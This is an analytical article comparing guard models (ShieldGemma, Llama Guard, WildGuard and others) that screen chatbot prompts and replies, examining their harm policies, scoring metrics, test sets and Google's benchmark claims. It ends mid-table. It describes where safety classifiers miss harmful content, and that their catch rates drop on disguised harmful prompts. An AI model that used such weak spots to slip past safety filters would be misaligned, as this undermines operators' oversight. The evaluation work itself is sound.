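# Independent tests of ShieldGemma against Llama Guard, WildGuard and other guard models

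## What guard models do and how they are scored

A guard model is a classifier that labels messages to a language model, or replies from one, as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models as filters, in addition to the chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests. Most guard models are also language models, usually fairly small, that their developers have trained further on thousands of labelled examples to produce a verdict instead of conversation.

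Three families of guard models appear repeatedly in the comparisons. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard in June 2024, and Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024. Google reported that ShieldGemma beat the other two, but several later tests by other groups rank it near the bottom. To interpret these results, it helps to know what each model takes in, what its developer counts as harmful, and how testers turn its output into a score.

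### Filtering the message and filtering the reply

In prompt classification, the guard classifies the user's message before the chatbot answers it. In response classification, it classifies the chatbot's reply before the user sees it, with the user's message as context. When the guard flags either one, the operator can send a stock refusal instead of the reply. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, tested this setup on Tulu-2, an open chatbot, with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Without a filter, the chatbot complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. With WildGuard checking both prompts and replies, it complied with 2.4% and refused one of the 250 harmless prompts. The researchers who ran this test also developed WildGuard, and several of them had built the dataset the prompts came from.

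The two judgments often differ for the same exchange. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a harmless question with a harmful answer, in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Harmful questions with harmless answers are more common, because chatbots refuse many harmful requests and a refusal is harmless. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* requires developers to leave the reply out of the input when checking a user's message, and to include both the message and the reply when checking a reply.

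Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and a guard model can judge that reasoning as well as the prompt and the final reply. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on all three. Sixteen scored highest on prompts, and 14 of those 16 scored lowest on reasoning.

### What goes in and what comes out

Meta built the first Llama Guard on its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and if the verdict is "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Since the verdict is the first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step), a developer can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama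 Guard 3 8B* describes the same method for the third version.

Because the category list is part of the input, a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Meta's red team, staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, and Inan and colleagues used three quarters of them for training. To teach the model to judge by the listed categories alone, they altered some of the training examples. In some they deleted categories that the example did not violate. In others they deleted every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe".

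Later versions keep the format. Meta based Llama Guard 2 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama Guard 3 has text versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one covers 14 categories. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also accepts images, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*.

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that Rao and colleagues trained on 86,759 examples, takes in the user's message and the reply and answers three yes-or-no questions at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The refusal question helps detect over-caution, which the harm questions alone can't reveal. If a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, for example, a useful answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless replies. WildGuard's input has no list of harm categories, so it applies the policy it learned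 from its training data, and its output does not name the kind of harm.

Google took a different route with ShieldGemma, which it built on its Gemma 2 models in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The input contains the message, or the message and the reply, together with the definition of a single harm, and ends by asking whether the text violates that definition. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". To check a message against six harms, a developer asks six questions. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, compute the score for each harm as

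$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

Here LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its first token, and LL(No) is the same for "No". The temperature T increases or reduces the difference between the two, and the smoothing term α moves the score towards one half. Zeng and colleagues set T to 1 and α to 0 in their tests, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

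If the model assigns 0.60 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No" and the rest to other tokens, the score is 0.75. With T at 2 it falls to 0.63, and with T back at 1 and α at 0.1 it is 0.70. Neither setting can move a score across 0.5, so an operator who flags everything above 0.5 gets the same verdicts whatever the values. The settings matter to an operator who picks another threshold or wants to treat the score as a degree of confidence.

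Zeng and colleagues use a message's highest score for any one harm as its overall score. A message that scores 0.72 for hate speech and 0.30 for harassment gets 0.72 overall. The rule is sensible, but each harm added to the list creates another chance of a false alarm, since one high score is enough.

These 2024 models are still the ones that testers use. Wu and colleagues ran ShieldGemma 2B and 9B beside all four generations of Llama Guard, and their 18 guards include no later text version from Google. The field around them has filled up:

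- Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters in the test by Wu and colleagues.
- Nemotron Safety Guard, from NVIDIA, is an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. It covers 23 categories and nine languages, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*.
- gpt-oss-safeguard comes from OpenAI, and Wu and colleagues tested its 20-billion-parameter version.
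- Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guard models.

### What each developer counts as harmful

A harm policy lists and defines the content that a model or dataset counts as harmful. The table lists the categories by subject. WildGuard's 13 categories come from the taxonomy behind its training data, and its developers also kept a catch-all for other harms.

| Subject | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
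|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate speech | Violence and hate | Hate | Stereotypes and discrimination; toxic language and hate speech |
| Abuse of an individual | Harassment | No category | Defamation only | No separate category |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit information | Sexual content | Sexual content; sex crimes; child exploitation | Sexual content |
| Violence | Violence (gratuitous or shocking) | Violence and hate | Violent crimes | Violence and physical harm |
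| Weapons | Dangerous content | Guns and illegal weapons | Indiscriminate weapons; non-violent crimes | No separate category |
| Self-harm | Dangerous content | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Mental health and over-reliance crisis |
| Fraud, theft, hacking | No category | Criminal planning | Non-violent crimes; code interpreter abuse | Fraud and illegal activities; cyberattacks |
| Privacy and copyright | No category | No category | Privacy; intellectual property | Private information; organisations' sensitive information; copyright |
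| False information | No category | No category | Defamation; elections | Misleading information; material harm by misinformation |
| Professional advice | No category | No category | Specialised advice | No category |
| Profanity | Obscenity and profanity | No category | No category | Toxic language |

ShieldGemma's policy differs most from the others on crime that poses no physical danger. WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard have a named category that covers requests for help with card fraud, but none of ShieldGemma's six definitions mentions fraud. If a test set counts such requests as harmful and a tester gives ShieldGemma only Google's definitions, the model will miss items that those definitions don't cover. However, ShieldGemma's policy forbids vulgar language, which Llama Guard's does not.

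Guard models can also define the same label differently. Under the first Llama Guard policy, a kind and supportive reply to a user who expresses an intent to self-harm still counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources. ShieldGemma's nearest definition covers content that harms oneself or others, such as instructions for suicide, yet Zeng and colleagues also write that their models do not directly predict self-harm. They trained the models on all six harms but report results for only four, because their test data contained only 40 examples of obscenity and 70 of violence. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score lower on their test set only because it follows another definition of harm.

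### How the scores work

Every measure in these comparisons starts from four counts, which are the harmful messages a guard flags, the harmful messages it misses, the harmless messages it flags and the harmless messages it lets through. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and a guard might flag 125 of the 1,000.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
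|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is the remainder, 0.20. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, 80 of 125, or 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

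$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} = 0.71$$

F1 depends on the class mix, the share of harmful items in the test. If the same guard is given 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, with recall still at 0.80 and the false alarm rate still at 0.05, it flags 400 of the harmful messages and 25 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86. The difference between an F1 of 0.86 on one test set and 0.71 on another may therefore be due entirely to the mix.

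Some testers instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. In the first example the harmless class has an F1 of 0.96, so macro F1 is 0.84, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.71. Macro F1 scores, such as those in *PL-Guard*'s Polish test of guard models (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), are therefore not directly comparable with ordinary F1 scores.

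A model that outputs a score rather than a verdict also needs a threshold, the score above which the operator flags an item. For example, a guard might give two harmful messages scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, it catches one harmful message, misses the other and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches both harmful messages, still with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 0.80. No other threshold does better, so 0.80 is the optimal F1.

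Finding the best threshold requires the correct labels for the test data, and an operator has no such labels for future traffic. Optimal F1 therefore shows what a model could achieve with ideal tuning. It also favours models that output scores over models that output only a verdict, whose F1 is fixed because they have no threshold to tune. Google's comparison has this bias, since Zeng and colleagues report optimal F1 for ShieldGemma but ordinary F1 for WildGuard, which they treat as having only binary output.

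AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each point where another harmful item is flagged. In the five-message example, precision is 1 when the first harmful message is flagged and two thirds when the second is, for an AU-PRC of 0.83. A model that assigned scores at random would get an AU-PRC roughly equal to the share of harmful items in the test, so AU-PRC also varies with class mix.

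Inan and colleagues used AU-PRC to measure how well Llama Guard adapts to a policy other than its own. On OpenAI's moderation data, the model scored 0.837 with its own categories in the input, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's descriptions plus two to four examples for each category. Most of the gain came with the examples. AU-PRC reflects only the order in which a model ranks items, so testers measure calibration separately, usually as expected calibration error. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it gives a score of 0.9.

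### The public test sets

Nearly every comparison uses the same few datasets. The counts below come from Rao and colleagues, who used all of these datasets to evaluate WildGuard. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the F1 of a guard that flags every item.

| Test set | What it contains | Items | Who labelled it | Share harmful | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
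| OpenAI Moderation | Text from a web crawl | 1,680 | Not given; labels follow OpenAI's categories | 31% | 0.47 |
| ToxicChat, test part | Real messages to the demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot | 2,853 | Human annotators | 13% | 0.23 |
| Aegis, test part | Prompts that people wrote to provoke a chatbot | 359 | Human annotators | 65% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, prompts | Requests for harmful behaviour | 239 | Harmful by design | 100% | 1.00 |
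| HarmBench, replies | Replies to harmful requests, most of them disguised | 602 | Not given | 45% | 0.62 |
| BeaverTails, sample | Replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot | 3,021 | Human annotators | 57% | 0.73 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | Synthetic requests, direct and disguised | 1,756 | Three human annotators, majority vote | 46% | 0.63 |
| WildGuardTest, replies | Language models' replies to those requests | 1,766 | Three human annotators, majority vote | 17% | 0.29 |
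| XSTest, replies | Replies to a test of exaggerated caution | 446 | Human annotators | 17% | 0.30 |

Some published F1 scores are lower than the flag-everything score in the last column. On the Aegis prompts, Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.74 for the first Llama Guard and 0.72 for the second, while flagging every prompt would score 0.79. This doesn't make the two models worse than a guard that blocks all traffic, because F1 gives no credit for the harmless messages that a guard lets through. But F1 on a mostly harmful set favors models that flag too readily. HarmBench is the extreme case because it has no harmless prompts, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall.

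A few of the names cover more than one set of data. The full ToxicChat has about 10,000 examples, and the 2,853 in the table are its test set. Human annotators decided its labels by strict majority, with at least three in agreement. BeaverTails has a test set of 33,400 items, from which Rao and colleagues drew a sample to limit costs. XSTest began as a list of prompts, many of them innocent questions containing alarming words, and Rao and colleagues added the replies. They report 368 harmful and 78 harmless replies in their text but the reverse in their table. The table must be right, or nearly so, because they count 178 refusals among the replies and refusals are almost never harmful, which leaves room for fewer than 300 harmful replies.

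RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) differs from the other test sets. It consists of sentence openings from web pages, with toxicity scores from an automatic tool, Perspective API. The share of harmful items depends on the score threshold a tester chooses, so it isn't fixed.

WildGuardTest also has limitations. Its prompts come from the same machine-generation process as WildGuard's training data, which gives that model an advantage. Its human annotators also disagreed fairly often. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful replies. Rao and colleagues took the majority label, dropped items without one, and checked the rest by hand wherever GPT-4 disagreed with it. Even so, because agreement on harmful replies was only moderate, a gap of one or two F1 points between guard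 models on that task is weak evidence that one is better.

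## Google's case that ShieldGemma outperforms Llama Guard and WildGuard

In the abstract of *ShieldGemma* (July 2024), Google claims that its models beat Llama Guard by 10.8% and WildGuard by 4.3% in AU-PRC on public benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues later write that all three sizes of ShieldGemma outperform every other model in the comparison. The two percentages are calculated correctly, but they cover only two outside datasets, and Google took the other models' scores on both from other papers.

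Google first argues that ShieldGemma gives operators more options, because it returns a separate probability for each harm and comes in three sizes. WildGuard returns a verdict without a probability, so an operator can't make it stricter about hate speech than about harassment. Most other developers offered only one size, although a filter on live traffic has to be fast, while a model that grades another model's answers offline can be slow. Zeng and colleagues also criticize earlier developers for giving too little detail about how to construct training data, and they describe their own method at length.

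### Training data that a language model wrote

Most of ShieldGemma's training examples are synthetic. Zeng and colleagues asked a language model, by default Google's Gemini, to list topics that could turn harmful in one of four categories (hate, dangerous content, sexual content, harassment), along with things people use chatbots for, such as emails and tweets. A model then wrote a request for each combination. "Chef", "stereotype", "report" and "hate speech" together produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Chefs are not a protected group, so a request like this can be harmless under Google's definition even when the combination includes "hate speech". Google therefore had human raters assign the labels.

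This step produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-reply pairs. One model then criticised batches of these examples and suggested how to make them harder or more varied. Another used the suggestions to write 20,000 new examples. Google added 14,000 from a public Anthropic dataset, for a total of 134,000.

Human labels are expensive, so Google selected 15,000 examples to send to raters. It grouped similar texts and picked mainly those for which Gemma 1, its previous open model, put the probability of a violation close to 0.5. About a tenth were texts on which Gemma 1 was confident, included in case it was wrong. Three people rated each example, and the majority decided the label. Google kept 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing, half of them prompts and half replies.

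Google started with 10,500 training examples, the same number Meta used for the first Llama Guard. The Allen Institute trained WildGuard on about eight times as many. Google then enlarged its set somewhat by adding copies of examples in which a model had swapped one identity term for another, such as one ethnicity for another, so that ShieldGemma would learn to treat groups alike.

### The results

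The two tables below give Google's full results, the first in F1 (optimal F1, according to Google's caption) and the second in AU-PRC. "Google prompts" and "Google replies" are the two halves of Google's own test set.

| F1 | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Google prompts | Google replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.743 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.753 |
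| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.782 | – |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.761 | 0.471 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.779 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.810 | 0.713 |

Google gives an AU-PRC for only six of the eight models.

| AU-PRC | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Google prompts | Google replies |
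|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.887 | 0.802 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.894 | 0.817 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.883 | 0.806 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.856 | 0.588 | 0.840 | – |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.847 | 0.626 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.847 | 0.749 |

The best score in every column comes from a ShieldGemma model. But the claim that all the ShieldGemma models outperform all the others is wrong. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's F1 of 0.708 is higher than the 2B model's 0.704 and the 9B model's 0.694, and only the 27B model beats it.

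In Google's results, ShieldGemma's size makes little difference. Averaged over the two outside datasets, the 2B and 9B models both have an F1 of 0.758 and the 27B model has 0.767. In AU-PRC, the 27B model is 1.6 points ahead of the 2B. An operator who accepts these numbers has little reason to pay for the 27B model, which is more than ten times the size of the 2B.

Both headline figures describe the 9B model, which Google chose because it is closest in size to its 7-billion-parameter rivals.

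| Measure | Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU-PRC | ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.8445 |
| AU-PRC | Llama Guard 1 | 0.847 | 0.626 | 0.7365 |
| | *Difference* | *+0.060* | *+0.156* | *+0.108* |
| F1 | ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.7575 |
| F1 | WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.7145 |
| | *Difference* | *+0.100* | *−0.014* | *+0.043* |

The "10.8%" and "4.3%" are differences in percentage points. As relative improvements they would be 14.7% and 6.0%. They also use different measures, because WildGuard has no AU-PRC, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how far WildGuard is ahead of Llama Guard. On F1, the 9B model leads the first Llama Guard by 7 points.

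ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard on both datasets, by a wider margin on ToxicChat. Its lead over WildGuard comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation. The Llama Guard in the abstract is the first version, from December 2023. Google gives only F1 scores for Llama Guard 2 and leaves out Llama Guard 3, whose model card from Meta carries a licence dated 23 July 2024, about a week before Google's paper.

### Scores from other people's tests

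Zeng and colleagues credit the rivals' scores on the outside datasets to Meta's original Llama Guard paper and a paper on NVIDIA's Aegis guard models. The AU-PRC figures for Llama Guard 1 and the OpenAI API match those in the Llama Guard paper. But the F1 figures for all five rival models, on both datasets, are identical to those of Rao and colleagues, whom Google's caption doesn't mention.

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) reran the first Llama Guard and got an AU-PRC of 0.845 on OpenAI Moderation, almost the same as Meta's figure, but 0.664 on ToxicChat, where Meta had reported 0.626. They gave the model its default list of harms, whereas Meta had given it a description of ToxicChat's own harms. With the NVIDIA scores, Google's lead would have been 9.0 points. That is still a clear lead, but the change shows how much a headline result can depend on which published scores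 a developer uses for a rival model.

Borrowing scores causes other mismatches. Rao and colleagues used only the test split of ToxicChat, while Google describes the whole dataset, so the models may not have classified the same messages. The GPT-4 row also seems to combine two versions. Google names the June 2023 version for its own runs, but the borrowed F1 scores match those that Rao and colleagues obtained with a January 2024 preview.

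The F1 scores also mix optimal F1 for ShieldGemma with ordinary F1 for WildGuard. The OpenAI API should in principle receive the same treatment as ShieldGemma, because it outputs probabilities, but its ToxicChat scores indicate that it did not. If a model's best possible F1 is $f$, its precision $p$ at any recall $r$ above $f/2$ can't exceed

$$p \le \frac{f\,r}{2r - f}$$

since a higher precision would push F1 above $f$. Precision can't exceed 1 either. For $f = 0.254$, the API's F1 on ToxicChat, the area under this ceiling is about 0.32. Google's table gives the API an AU-PRC of 0.588, nearly twice as much. If both scores describe the same messages, 0.254 must be the F1 at some fixed threshold, and the API's optimal F1 must be considerably higher.

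The first Llama Guard probably has the same handicap, because its F1 scores also come from Rao and colleagues, who report ordinary F1. The handicap weakens the comparison with WildGuard but doesn't affect the AU-PRC comparison with Llama Guard, which needs no threshold. An unknown part of the 4.3 points comes from choosing the threshold after the fact, and on ToxicChat the 9B model lost to WildGuard even with that advantage.

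### Google's own test sets

The other two test sets were made by the same process as ShieldGemma's training data. The same generator wrote most of the texts, and the raters judged both the training and test data by Google's policy. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they compare ShieldGemma with GPT-4 on individual harms, saying they expected a gap because they had trained their models on similar data and GPT-4 had no such training. The same reasoning applies to WildGuard, which trails the 9B model by 4.9 points of F1 on Google's prompts and by 9.7 on its replies, but Google doesn't mention this in that comparison.

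Of the test's 4,500 examples, 2,671 are harmless. Raters marked 895 of the harmful examples, almost half, as hate speech. They marked 383 as dangerous content, 360 as sexual content and 239 as harassment, with some examples in more than one category. Google's six definitions leave out fraud, hacking and privacy, so WildGuard's training on those subjects does not help its score.

Google scored each harm separately, counting texts that violate only some other rule as harmless. All ShieldGemma sizes beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on every harm, partly because GPT-4 also flagged 76% of the hate speech as harassment. Google counts this as confusion between harms, though an abusive message about someone's religion could reasonably fit both definitions. Google presents ShieldGemma's separate probability for each harm as its advantage, but the comparison does not include Llama Guard or WildGuard. The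 paper therefore has no evidence that this feature works better than Llama Guard's version, which can also judge one category at a time.

Google tested ShieldGemma's classification of replies only on its own data. Its comparison also included no outside set of disguised harmful requests, the category where Rao and colleagues had reported WildGuard's largest gains a month earlier.

### Google's warning about harm policies

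Zeng and colleagues warn that guard models are difficult to compare directly because datasets cover different harms and define the same harm differently, and because most guard models give only a safe-or-unsafe verdict with no breakdown by harm. They therefore ran two comparisons, one of overall verdicts and one for each harm. In the overall comparison, they adapted ShieldGemma's instructions for only one of the two outside datasets.

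The OpenAI Moderation dataset has eight categories, including self-harm, which ShieldGemma doesn't predict directly. Google therefore replaced its own definitions with OpenAI's, asked ShieldGemma about each one and kept the highest probability. It also entered each text as a chatbot's reply to an empty user message, because the dataset consists of web text that resembles neither prompts nor replies. For ToxicChat, Google used its own six definitions, reasoning that together they cover what ToxicChat means by toxicity.

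Meta had given Llama Guard OpenAI's categories in the same way, so the comparison with Llama Guard on the OpenAI Moderation dataset is fair in this respect. WildGuard could apply only the policy it was trained on, so its 10-point deficit on that dataset, the whole basis of the 4.3% claim, could partly reflect a different definition of harm. The result would still matter to an operator with an unusual policy, since ShieldGemma, unlike WildGuard, can follow new definitions.

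Google lists two other limitations relevant to the ranking. It says the models may be "overly conservative" in what they count as a violation, and that operators should adjust the threshold to their use. It also says the evidence that ShieldGemma works on unfamiliar data needs further experiments on other datasets.

### What the developers of Llama Guard and WildGuard claimed

Meta reported its strongest results for the first Llama Guard on Meta's own data. On labelled examples that Inan and colleagues had kept out of training, Llama Guard had an AU-PRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for the OpenAI API and 0.728 and 0.699 for Google's Perspective API. On ToxicChat, its score fell to 0.626, still ahead of the OpenAI API at 0.588 and Perspective at 0.532. On OpenAI Moderation, it scored 0.847, just behind the OpenAI API's 0.856.

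A large part of Llama Guard's lead on Meta's own test reflects differences in policy. For prompts about guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard scored 0.798 and the OpenAI API scored 0.035, but the API has no category for weapons. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that every test set follows its own list of harms, and they treat the results on their own data as a measure of how well the method can work when the policy matches. Their comparison didn't include another guard model of the same kind.

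In a test of how quickly it learns a new policy, Llama Guard was trained further on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data and did about as well as a plain Llama 2 model trained on all of it. This supports the claim that Llama Guard is a good starting point for operators with their own labelled examples, a more modest claim than ranking it first.

Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard more widely. On five public sets of prompts, its average F1 was 0.861, compared with 0.846 for GPT-4, 0.770 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.744 for the first Llama Guard. On the prompts in their own test set, WildGuardTest, it scored 0.889, compared with 0.879 for GPT-4 and 0.709 for Llama Guard 2. The gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 was widest on disguised prompts, where they scored 0.855 and 0.461.

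The case is weaker for replies. On four public sets, WildGuard averaged 0.824, barely above GPT-4 at 0.820 and MD-Judge, an open guard model for replies, at 0.809. On WildGuardTest's replies, it scored 0.754, behind GPT-4 (0.773) and MD-Judge (0.768).

The WildGuard paper reports a 26.4% improvement in detecting refusals, which is a relative gain. WildGuard's F1 was 0.886, compared with 0.701 for the only other open model built for that task, a difference of 18.5 points. The paper's 3.9% lead over GPT-4 on disguised prompts is a difference in points, like Google's figures. Comparing the 26.4% in the WildGuard abstract with the 10.8% in Google's would therefore be misleading even if the two tests had measured the same thing.

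WildGuard's scores on the five public sets also help explain the conflict with Google's ranking. Its F1 was 0.894 on the Aegis prompts, 0.995 on SimpleSafetyTests (100 prompts about severe risks) and 0.989 on HarmBench, but 0.708 on ToxicChat and 0.721 on OpenAI Moderation, the two outside datasets Google used. This doesn't prove that Google picked them because WildGuard did worst on them, since Meta had used the same pair in 2023. High scores are also easier to reach on HarmBench, because it has no harmless prompts. But an average over two datasets is weak evidence of performance on the other three, and Google did not report ShieldGemma's scores on those.

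The effect of training data also shows most clearly on ToxicChat. When Rao and colleagues left out the real messages from chatbot users, which made up about 2% of WildGuard's training examples, its F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. ShieldGemma, trained mostly on synthetic data, scored a respectable 0.694 to 0.729 on the same dataset. This is the best support in the ShieldGemma paper for Google's claim that synthetic data carries over to real traffic.

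Meta made similar claims for Llama Guard 3. According to the model description in Microsoft's catalogue, Llama Guard 3 beat Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 on Meta's internal test, with far fewer false alarms. That test is based on the same list of hazards that Meta trained the model to detect. On the public XSTest, Llama Guard 3 had the same F1 score as Llama Guard 2 and raised fewer false alarms.

### How the ranking spread

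Google's *ShieldGemma model card* still lists the 2024 scores, on a site that now advertises Gemma 4, although ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2. The card describes only four of the six harms defined in the paper, and gives the wording of the instructions only for those four. Google's ToxicChat test used all six definitions, so a developer who wants to repeat it has to get the other two from the paper.

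Other papers have repeated the ranking without testing it. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, says experiments show ShieldGemma outperforming both Llama Guard and WildGuard, but cites only Google's paper as evidence. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on another set of guardrails, repeats the claim less accurately, saying ShieldGemma improves on "models like LlamaGuard and WildGuard" by 10.8%. Google's figure for WildGuard was 4.3 points, measured in F1 instead of AU-PRC.

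## Independent tests that rank ShieldGemma near the bottom

Since Google published its results, testers with no guard model of their own in the ranking have run ShieldGemma on many more datasets. It finished in the bottom third in each of three broad comparisons. That agreement is the main evidence against ShieldGemma, because each comparison has flaws that would make it weak evidence alone. The three differ on which rivals beat ShieldGemma and what kind of mistakes it makes.

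### Forty datasets instead of two

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench in November 2024 at EMNLP, a language technology conference. The benchmark pools 40 safety datasets, five of them new. According to *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), the researchers first tested 13 models, mostly Llama Guard variants and older content filters. In 2025 they opened a public leaderboard, which listed 15 models by October.

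The English part of the leaderboard has one column for more than 30,000 prompts and another for more than 33,000 single exchanges in which the guard judges the reply. The table gives F1 for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | English prompts | English replies |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 0.901 | 0.862 |
| MD-Judge v0.1 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 0.850 | 0.787 |
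| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.825 | 0.774 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | 0.816 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.780 | 0.773 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.774 | 0.613 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.772 | 0.649 |

The two ShieldGemma models are in the last two places in both columns. The overall average also includes prompts in four other languages, and on it they rank 13th and 14th, just ahead of the smallest Llama Guard.

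These scores contradict Google's comparison with the first Llama Guard. ShieldGemma 9B led that model by 7 points of F1 on Google's two outside datasets, but on GuardBench it trails by 4 points on prompts and 6 on replies. The first two Llama Guards, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Aegis models all beat ShieldGemma on both prompts and replies, and all are older, so newer competition doesn't explain the result.

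The reply scores matter most because Google tested replies only on its own data. ShieldGemma 9B trails Llama Guard 3 8B by 5 points on prompts and by 16 on replies. It also does worse on replies than the 2B model.

GuardBench reports F1 instead of AU-PRC, Google's headline measure, because it found that AU-PRC overweights precision and hides weak recall. This objection has some force, but F1 alone doesn't show whether a model ranks items poorly, which an operator can't fix, or has a badly placed threshold, which an operator can fix. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell which problem ShieldGemma has, or whether it misses too much or flags too much.

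In October 2025 the leaderboard's sections on detailed results and on reproducing the scores still read "Coming soon". WildGuard was not among the 15 models, so GuardBench bears only on Google's claim about Llama Guard. GuardBench acknowledges that the field has no generally accepted list of unsafe content, so a pooled score mixes the harm policies of 40 datasets.

IBM built six of the top ten models, and IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* promotes the leaderboard as the first independent measure of guard models. IBM did not run the test, but it has an obvious interest in describing the leaderboard that way. The article doesn't discuss ShieldGemma.

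ShieldGemma also trailed another guard model in a smaller test by Mozilla.ai, the AI company that Mozilla founded. Mozilla.ai tests guard models for its software library and publishes the scores in its documentation. It used OpenAI Moderation, one of the datasets Google chose and the one that accounted for ShieldGemma's entire lead over WildGuard in Google's results. Mozilla.ai's page *shield gemma* reports an F1 of 0.769 for the model, and *nemotron content safety* reports 0.824 for an NVIDIA guard in the same test setup.

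### What ShieldGemma misses

Harsh and colleagues did include WildGuard in their comparison of 14 open models on 79,331 English items, but they tested only the 2B version of ShieldGemma. They work at Domyn, an AI company, and presented the comparison at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

They started from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, profanity, threats, and health misinformation. They removed items about cybercrime, fraud, privacy and copyright. Most of these removals should help ShieldGemma, whose definitions don't cover those subjects.

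Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. ShieldGemma comes 11th. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the recall and precision they report.

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.840 | 0.46 | 0.688 | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 0.773 | 0.31 | 0.749 | 0.761 |
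| WildGuard 7B | 0.738 | 0.33 | 0.729 | 0.734 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.768 | 0.726 |
| PoliteGuard | 0.587 | 0.54 | 0.569 | 0.578 |
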